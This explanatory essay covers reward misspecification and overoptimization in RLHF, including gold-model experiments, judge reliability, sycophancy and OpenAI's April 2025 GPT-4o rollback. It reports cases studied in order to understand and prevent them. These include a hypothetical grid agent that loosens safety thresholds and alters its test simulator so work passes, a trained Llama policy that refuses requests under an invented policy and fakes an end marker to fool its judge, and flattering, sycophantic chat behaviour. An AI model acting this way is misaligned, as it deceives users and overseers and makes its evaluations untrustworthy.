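In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine what would make optimizing a wrong reward worse than doing nothing useful, a far more serious failure than a chatbot padding its answers. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected r̂. Rewards depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it, and r* lies between −1 and 1.

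They define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected r* of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or r*. For example, an untrained robot falls over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected r* from competently optimizing a reward function that contains no information about r*. A highly capable robot that did this might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. An outcome is catastrophic if expected r* falls below a threshold V† between these baselines.

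Their main theorem gives the least information about r* that r̂ must contain to avoid catastrophe. In bits, it is at least

(1/p)·KL(V†‖q),

where KL(V†‖q) is the divergence between two coin flips with those chances of heads, q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and p is the largest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The first factor is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. It isn't enough to identify one good outcome; r̂ has to rank a good one first among whatever turns out to be possible.

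The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is bad says nothing about any other.
- r* is independent of which outcome distributions the agent can attain.
- Given r*, the designer's choice of r̂ doesn't depend on the environment.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the exact maximum of a fixed r̂.

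The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout a cell and independent rewards across cells. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching a cell. They argue that this may make little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, which would make a large cell no easier to reach than a single outcome. But if a few broad concepts, such as whether people get hurt, determined most of r*, the cells could be so broad that the agent could almost always reach a given one, and the bound would be small.

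The size of the bound also depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p equal to one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about preferences, but it isn't obviously impossible to obtain. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount by supposing that specifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes, and multiplying this by millions or billions of contingencies. Someone who doubts their conclusion can accept the theorem and dispute those quantities.

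One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise the risk of a large blackout. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get its changes accepted. The designer could fix this reward once somebody noticed the problem, but the theorem concerns the number of such failures that nobody has listed.

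A weaker optimizer can still do well with the same kind of reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any positive amount of information, some r̂ containing no more than that amount beats the contemporary value at some optimization strength. Their limited agent follows a tilted policy, with the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies in place of π0, so the covariance identity explains the result. A proxy that is even slightly positively correlated with r* among these starting policies improves the outcome at first. The proof shows that a suitable strength exists, but finding it would require knowing when the covariance with r* reaches zero.

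## How does quality change as the learned reward is pushed higher?

Plotting true quality against optimization strength requires the population reward r* of each optimized policy's answers. Asking people is expensive, because the differences are often small and a curve needs many points. Researchers therefore usually replace people with a large reward model, called the gold reward model, and treat its scores as the true reward. They use the gold model to label pairs of answers, train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, and optimize a policy against the proxy. They can then score the policy's answers with the gold model at as many stages of optimization as they like.

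### The 2022 curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure an effect that many had noticed but few had quantified. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty.

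With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

Each method has its own fitted α and β. Roughly, α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly it turns down later. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

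Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000 (about 10). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score.

Larger proxies had a smaller β with both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, so the main difference with larger proxies was that quality began to fall later. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 1/2 to 1/3 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4 and raise it from 1.36 to 2.46.

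More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Proxies reached 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster as data increased, but α and β showed no clear pattern.

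A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The optimization method made a larger difference than policy size. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the same divergence represents different amounts of optimization under the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

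Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mostly to extrapolation, because with independent normal noise alone, true quality would keep rising. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and optimization would then produce answers far longer than any in the data. They think noise explains why the gold score initially rises more slowly than the proxy score, and extrapolation explains most of β.

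### How much improvement can the data support?

The 2022 study did not settle how far a developer with a given number of comparisons should optimize. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simple model of selection. In the model, the gold rewards of a large stock of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The reference policy also chooses answers independently of the rewards, so their average gold reward is μ.

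A new policy may use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed K. Aouad and colleagues prove that its expected gain over μ is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain once using only the limit on drift and once using only the number of comparisons. The smaller bound applies.

**The limit on drift.** Under the reference policy, the chosen response has a normally distributed reward, so the log of the average of exp(t·(R − μ)) is at most t²σ²/2 for any positive t. (R is the reward of the chosen response.) The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which earlier gave a bound on the average error, now gives

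gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K). This holds even for a policy chosen with exact knowledge of every reward, and it explains why the 2022 curves initially rise roughly with √KL.

**The number of comparisons.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, whose expected reward therefore stays at μ. A policy can only gain by choosing well among the compared responses that suit the prompt, of which there are at most 2pM on average. Let Z be the largest value of R − μ among them, or zero if none is positive. The gain can't exceed the average of Z. Since exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t·(R − μ)) over these responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). The exponential is convex, so the average of Z is at most the log of that quantity divided by t:

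gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the previous bound with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its minimum is σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.1 and M = 10,000. With K = 2, the gain is at most 2.0. The bound reaches 3.9 at K = 7.6, and allowing more drift doesn't raise it further. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would let the bound rise to 4.9, but the policy would need K = 12.2 to reach it.

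To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair of them once. If the labels are exact, these comparisons give the full ranking. The reference policy draws uniformly from the ranked responses that suit the prompt. The new policy draws up to e^K of them at random and returns the best, which keeps its divergence within K. Its gain is the expected maximum of that many normal variables, or about σ·√(2K) when K is large and there are enough responses to draw from. Bradley–Terry labels are noisy, so with them the construction ranks each response by the share of its comparisons it wins, which is its Borda score within the set. The loss from the noise goes to zero as the set grows.

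Because this construction ranks only about √(2M) responses, its gain levels off at about σ·√(2·log(p√(2M))). If p stays fixed while M grows, this limit is below the upper bound by a factor of at most √2. The achievable gain therefore grows like √min(log M, K), up to constants.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow like log(pM). With slower growth they forgo improvements that their data could support, and with faster growth they risk over-optimization. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so this means increasing N in proportion to M. The rule doesn't determine N for a first dataset, because p is a stylized quantity that developers can't look up.

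### Why the theory predicts a plateau

The bound limits how high quality can go, but it doesn't imply that quality falls when K is too large. Nor does quality fall with the proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof, which gives each response its posterior mean, the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Any policy a developer builds from those comparisons then has an expected gold reward equal to its expected proxy reward. Raising K only enlarges the set of permitted policies, so the best expected proxy reward can't go down, and neither can the expected gold reward of the policy that achieves it. Quality rises until the comparisons allow no further improvement, then levels off.

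A fitted reward model has no such guarantee. In the painkiller question, a vague answer is worth 0 and a correct one is worth 1. Labellers rarely saw a third answer, which is confident and neatly formatted. Suppose that, given the comparisons, this answer has a one in four chance of being accurate and worth 2, and otherwise gives the wrong dose and is worth −2. Its posterior mean is then −1. If a developer optimizes the posterior mean, the policy moves towards the correct answer and gives it every time once K reaches 0.97, so raising K further changes nothing. But a reward model that has learned to score neat formatting highly might give the formatted answer a 2. With strong optimization against that score, the policy gives the formatted answer every time, and its expected value falls to −1, below the reference policy's.

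Quality declines rather than plateaus only when the covariance between r̂ and true quality is negative. The size of the error doesn't determine which happens. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N can't lower expected quality if the proxy exceeds the true reward by the same constant everywhere, however large that constant is.

The posterior mean is also hard to compute, because doing so requires knowing the true distribution of rewards and the true process that produces labels. If the posterior mean describes labellers whose tastes differ from the users', the proxy reward does not equal the true reward.

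### The 2026 experiment

Aouad and colleagues then tested how the peak depends on M. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and they trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot queries, they sampled 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and arranged them into 300 pairs. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by increasing the number of prompts from two to 1,000.

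They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They ran best-of-N for values of N up to 8,192, where the KL divergence is about 8, and recorded the highest average gold score across these values. They repeated this with the tilted policy by reweighting the same responses. They then fitted a + b·√log M to the peak scores. An R² of 1 would mean the curve passes through every point.

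| Proxy size | Labels | R², best-of-N | R², tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The noisy labels came from the Bradley–Terry model and reversed about a third of the gold model's choices. The fits were still good, but less close than with exact labels.

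The results clearly rule out a peak that grows much faster than log M. For the 0.6-billion proxy with exact labels and best-of-N, a curve in √M had an R² of only 0.803, and a straight line in M had 0.571. The evidence is much weaker on whether the peak follows √log M or log M. For the same proxy, log M had an R² of 0.990 with exact labels, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than √log M, at 0.954 against 0.951. Paired tests found no significant difference between the two for this proxy, but they favored √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

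The two curves are hard to separate because they have almost the same shape over this range. At ten values of M evenly spaced in √log M between 600 and 300,000, a straight line in √log M fits log M with an R² of 0.998. Telling them apart reliably would require much less noise or a far wider range of M.

Returns from additional comparisons diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40 percent (√(12.6/6.4) ≈ 1.40). The fitted curves also contain a free constant a, so the measured increase need not be 40 percent, and the good fits don't show that the gain is proportional to √log M.

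In the theory, comparisons help only with responses that someone has compared, but in the experiment no test prompt appeared in training, so every improvement came from the proxy generalizing to new prompts. The parameter p is meant to represent this generalization in a stylized way. The gold scores also didn't follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes. In four prompts that the researchers examined, they were skewed towards low values. The law may hold even when its assumptions don't, but the close fit is not strong evidence that the theory describes the mechanism.

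The advice about K has two further limits. The fits describe how high the peak is, but the advice is about how far to optimize to reach it. The researchers also found each peak by checking the gold model at every N. A developer can't check r* this way, so these gains are what a developer would get if they always knew when to stop.

### When the gold score keeps rising

Some pipelines use language models as judges, and these can be reasoning models, which write out an analysis before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to optimize against. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, some with reasoning and some without.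 They then trained three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the chat models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

With judges that didn't reason, the results resembled those of 2022. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. None of the four KL penalties tried with that judge and a Llama policy prevented it.

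The gold score of policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Under the usual interpretation of a gold-model experiment, these policies had improved without over-optimization.

The researchers read the answers of the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that they fooled the gold judge. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, the model refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade writing text. It then printed a fake end-of-response marker, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer a 9. The judge's instructions already warned about answers designed to win high scores, and several attempts to strengthen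 the instructions didn't help. The model used this strategy consistently across the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In this study, GPT-4.1 judged the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark by comparing each model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the creative-writing questions, the Llama policy scored 89.6 percent, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, used similar tricks and scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on difficult general prompts, where o3 scored 86.8.

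Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might break down once models could. An 8-billion-parameter model has now found such a strategy through ordinary reinforcement learning, although "deliberate" may not be the right word for it. The model's gold score rises while its answers become useless.

How well a judge agreed with the gold judge before training did not predict which curve would follow:

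| Judge used for training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 4 billion, developed its own reasoning | 85.1 | High reward from the training judge only |
| 8 billion, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, developed its own reasoning | 86.0 | High reward from the training judge only |
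| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with checklists from the gold judge | 89.7 | High reward from the training judge only |

Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. The judges in the first and third rows trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Those in the second and fourth rows learned to reason by reinforcement learning on the scores alone. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than one point in agreement, yet only the one trained on the reasoning produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained on that reasoning also picks up the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool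 the small judge can fool the large one too. The judge's size also matters, since the gold judge's scores eventually fell for policies trained with 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judges.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) seem at first to contradict this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories and rated them with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had learned from votes on Reddit stories and gave verdicts without reasoning. Judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, but training with judges that only gave a verdict produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The ratings of those policies also fell less between the peak and the end of training, by an average of 60 points compared with 130 on the Elo scale, which rates contestants by their wins and losses.

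Differences between the two studies may explain their conflicting results. The reasoning judges in the story experiment were trained by reinforcement learning alone, a method that also failed in the study by Liu and colleagues. In both studies, the most successful judges were those trained to work most like the gold judge, which reasoned in one study but not in the other. Raychev and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage may come from preferences that the small judges share with the gold judge. When they had a different, larger model compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

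Their results support the 2022 finding about size. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger verdict-only judges led to higher gold ratings, up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The results also show again how much a gold rating can fail to reflect. When the policy and the verdict-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94 percent of the stories written at the peak gold rating opened with the same line.

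### What a gold model leaves out

A riddle from the 2022 study illustrates the problem. The model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. The best of 30,000 by the proxy's score defined a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, so the extra sampling had improved the answer by the experiment's standard.

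Better gold models could make such mistakes rarer. A more basic limit is that the gold model in these experiments both labels the training pairs and scores the final policy, so the labellers and the users are the same judge. This setup rules out disagreement among users and labellers who don't represent them. A decline in the gold score then mostly reflects having too few comparisons, a proxy too small to represent the gold model, or responses unlike those the comparisons covered. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

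The omission can reverse the conclusion. In the 70/30 example, B is worth 0.9 to users on average and A only 0.7, but A wins most comparisons. A gold model that scored answers by these averages would always label B as better. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, optimizing against a proxy trained on those labels would raise the average value from 0.8 towards 0.9. If the proxy were trained on the users' own labels instead, optimization would lower the average value from the first step, from 0.8 towards 0.7, and the curve would have no peak.

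Researchers could simulate some of the disagreement among users by using several gold models with different preferences, one for each group of users, and taking labels from a biased sample of them. This would show how sensitive the curves are to a chosen kind of disagreement. Researchers would still have to measure how much real users disagree and how far labellers differ from them.

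## How can the gap be measured with real people?

A developer can't observe r* directly but can collect data that depend on it, such as labellers' choices between answers, ratings on a scale, users' clicks, and how users fare later. Each is evidence about r* only under some assumption about how people's responses relate to what they value.

The easiest check reuses the labellers' comparisons. The developer sets some aside before fitting r̂, then measures how often r̂ scores the chosen answer above the rejected one on these. This share is the reward model's held-out accuracy.

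### What held-out accuracy misses

Held-out comparisons can reveal overfitting, but they usually have the same labellers, question and source of responses as the training comparisons, so they share any errors these introduce.

The wrong reward can even be more accurate than the right one. In the 70/30 example, answer A wins 52.6 percent of comparisons, although B is worth more to users on average. A reward that ranks A first is therefore 52.6 percent accurate, while r*, which ranks B first, is 47.4 percent accurate. A developer who keeps the more accurate reward will train the model to give the worse answer.

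The example also shows why low accuracy is hard to interpret. No reward function can exceed 52.6 percent here, because people disagree and don't always choose what they value more. Lambert and Calandra (2023) reported in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models in practice often reached only 60 to 75 percent. Presumably some of the shortfall came from disagreement among labellers and some from error in the reward, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much came from each.

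Accuracy also depends on which responses people compare. In the painkiller example, suppose that labellers always choose the answer with the higher population reward. When pairs of different answers are drawn from π0, r̂ scores the labellers' choice higher in 92 percent of them. When the pairs are drawn from the tilted policy, this falls to 72 percent at η = 1 and 1 percent at η = 4, because nearly every pair at η = 4 includes the wrong dose.

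### From an accurate reward model to a good policy

Lambert and Calandra called the general problem objective mismatch, a term from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions. The most accurate predictions don't necessarily produce the best plans. In RLHF, reward-model training, policy training and evaluation each have their own measure of success, and a higher score at one stage need not mean a better result at the next. Lambert and Calandra also noted that preference data doesn't match the end users, and they criticized assuming that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process.

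Their paper proposed research directions but did not measure the mismatch. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) later tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of a policy. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 sampling results on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

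The relation between benchmark score and performance was much weaker when 17 of the reward models were used to train a policy with PPO than in best-of-16 sampling. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, as long as they resembled the policy in starting model and training prompts. If a reward model started from a different model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts, the policy's results dropped sharply, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. A plausible reason is that best-of-16 only selects among the starting policy's answers, while PPO can move the policy further from them.

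*R-Align* (2026) found a similarly weak relation for reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracies on one benchmark all fell between 73 and 76 percent, and these had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained policy's performance. A score that excluded correct verdicts reached by faulty reasoning had a correlation of 0.95.

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but training doesn't. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable weight for each response. Gradient training changes the weight on response y at the rate

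π(y)·(r̂(y) − E_π[r̂]).

Scoring a bad answer 0.2 instead of 0.1 usually does no harm if the policy's average score is 0.5, because training lowers the probability of answers that score below the average. An error can even help if it lowers the score of a mediocre answer that π0 produces often. Scored correctly, that answer can gain so much probability early in training that the policy takes very long to reach a better but rarer one.

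Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely affect training. The probability that counts as small enough shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so this protection weakens as optimization continues. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that rare, overrated answers can take over a policy. The researchers also developed versions of accuracy that weight harmful errors more heavily. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

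All of this concerns how well r̂ guides a policy towards a chosen standard. Malik and colleagues chose a set of benchmark tasks, most of which have checkable answers. Even a perfect correlation with scores on these tasks wouldn't show that users value the answers.

### Forecasting human gain from repeated ratings

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses human ratings to forecast how much quality will improve if a developer gently optimizes a given proxy. The method requires at least two people to rate each item in a sample.

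The forecast follows from the covariance identity. Let J be an item's average human rating and K the KL divergence from the starting distribution. When η is small, tilting raises the average rating by about η·Cov(J, r̂), and K is about η²·Var(r̂)/2. Solving the second expression for η and substituting it into the first gives

gain ≈ A·√K, with A = √2·Cov(J, r̂)/σ_r̂,

where σ_r̂ is the standard deviation of the proxy's scores. Equivalently, A·√K is the correlation between rating and score times σ_J·√(2K), the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived for a policy with perfect knowledge of normally distributed rewards.

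A more accurate forecast adds a second term, B·K. Writing Z for the proxy's score in standard deviations from its mean, and J̄ for the rating minus its mean,

B = E[J̄·Z²] − (2/3)·E[J̄·Z]·E[Z³].

The first part is positive if items with extreme scores, high or low, have above-average ratings. The second part corrects for skew in the scores, because skew changes how much tilting a given K allows. If A is positive and B is negative, the gain starts to level off.

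If people rated the painkiller answers at their population rewards, A would be 0.42 and B would be −0.38. At K = 0.10, the formula would then forecast a gain of 0.094 (0.132 from the first term alone), while the true gain is 0.079. The forecast is only good near π0. At η = 2, where K is 0.71, the formula still gives a gain of 0.08, but users lose 0.20.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They usually took one rater's scores as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as the target. Leaving the proxy rater out of the average keeps that rater's random errors from counting as agreement between proxy and target. In another test, they used GPT-4o's scores as the proxy. They estimated A and B from 30 percent of the items, forecast the gain on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The results at K = 0.10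 are below, with each row in the units of its own rating scale.

| Items and proxy | Average gain | Forecast error, A and B | Forecast error, A only | Forecast error, consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human rater | 0.2147 | 0.0174 | 0.0310 | 0.0880 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.0680 | 0.0118 | 0.0165 | 0.1508 |
| Translations, human rater | 0.8524 | 0.0846 | 0.1298 | 0.6230 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.3327 | 0.0148 | 0.0162 | 0.0207 |

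The forecast in the last column is calculated only from the spread of the ratings and of the proxy's scores, on the assumption that the proxy's errors are unrelated to quality. With GPT-4o as the proxy, this forecast was worse than predicting no gain. Consistent ratings make it possible to measure human judgments, but they aren't evidence that the proxy's scores match those judgments.

Having the ratings matters more than the particular formula. A standard method that fits a non-decreasing curve of ratings against proxy scores did about as well. Collecting a second rating for each of 300 items takes only 300 extra judgments.

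The main limitation is that the optimization was weak. The gains came from giving more weight to high-scoring items that people had already rated, rather than from generating new ones. Even best-of-2 sampling typically has a KL divergence of about 0.19, well outside the tested range. Choi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO, but the target came from a second reward model rather than from people. The gain was 0.021, about half of what tilting would have achieved at the same divergence. Items used for estimation and testing could also share prompts and source systems, so the results don't establish that the forecast works on new kinds of prompt.

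Unlike single comparisons, ratings can record how strongly people feel. If users in the 70/30 example rated both answers on a common scale, B would correctly get the higher average. This works only if people use the scale in the same way and the raters represent the users.

### When labellers reward agreement

A rater may like an answer because it agrees with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examine when this preference ends up in the model's behavior. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the prompt expresses. For such a prompt, let p be the share of π0's answers that agree with the user, while the rest correct the mistake. Let m₁ be the average of exp(η·r̂) over agreeing answers and m₀ the average over correcting ones. The tilted policy changes the share of agreeing answers by

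p·(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where Z is the normalizing sum. Optimization therefore makes agreement more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When η is small, this reduces to whether agreeing answers have a higher average learned reward.

A mixed pair contains one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers correctly and comparisons are unlimited, the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair.

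Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when this average is negative. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing answers are polite and beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent are absurd and win only 0.5 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of mixed pairs, but their average log-odds are 0.9·0.41 − 0.1·5.29 ≈ −0.16. Very weak optimization makes agreement slightly rarer, because the absurd answers lose probability. Agreement becomes more common than under π0 once η exceeds about 0.14, because the polite answers then gain more probability than the absurd ones lose. If π0 agrees half the time, the tilted policy agrees 57 percent of the time at η = 1.

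The link between labels and reward can fail when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. Labellers prefer b to d 98 percent of the time, d to c 94 percent and c to b 64 percent. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. The average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32, mostly because labellers prefer b to d so often, yet the fitted reward is 0.07 lower on average for agreeing answers.

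The fit goes in the opposite direction from the average log-odds because it reproduces the average share of mixed pairs that agreeing answers win, which is only 48 percent here. A developer who estimated the labellers' bias from log-odds would therefore predict the wrong direction under weak optimization. Shapira and colleagues prove that the prediction is right if the average log-odds are large enough compared with the fitted model's errors on mixed pairs.

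A further test used three open reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and a large set of prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, the test compared the average reward of 64 generated responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling from a different model became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

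The experiment supports the step from reward to behavior, but it starts with reward models that were already trained and doesn't measure the labeller bias that may have shaped them. The agreeing and correcting responses also came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone or length as well as content. One prompt asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is hardly an error.

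Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief tends to prefer answers that agree with it. A thumbs-up button in a chat product collects judgments this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

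Before release, the update generally did well on fixed test sets. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but testers weren't specifically looking for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the positive results.

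By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to testers' impressions, and offer some users an optional early test phase.

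The A/B test avoided two of the usual problems because real users judged the updated model on their own prompts. They approved of the update, but the test still didn't reveal behavior that OpenAI soon judged unacceptable. A thumbs-up records only that an answer pleased someone at the time, and an answer that validates a person's anger may do so.

The posts don't establish that the update lowered the population reward. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test or the rollout, and it judged the model partly against its own published principles for model behavior. Users who complained may have differed from those who were satisfied. OpenAI released several changes together, so the posts also can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

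Whether approval of flattery counts as an error depends on what r* means. A model that flatters people who enjoy flattery may be doing well if r* is the value users place on an answer when they read it. The same answer may be worth much less if r* is the value they would place on it after seeing its consequences. Collecting more ratings made at the time of reading can't settle which of these values a developer should pursue.

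### Measuring the new policy

Developers can also measure the new policy itself, in ways that differ in who judges it and when.

| Measurement | What it can detect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh comparisons by labellers | Overrated answers that the new policy now gives often | Differences between labellers and users, and faults that labellers can't recognize |
| A/B test with users | Effects of using unrepresentative labellers or prompts | Harm that users don't notice during the test, and harm too rare to appear in it |
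| Delayed outcomes | Answers that please users at first but serve them badly | Effects that nobody thought to measure, and which answers caused the change |

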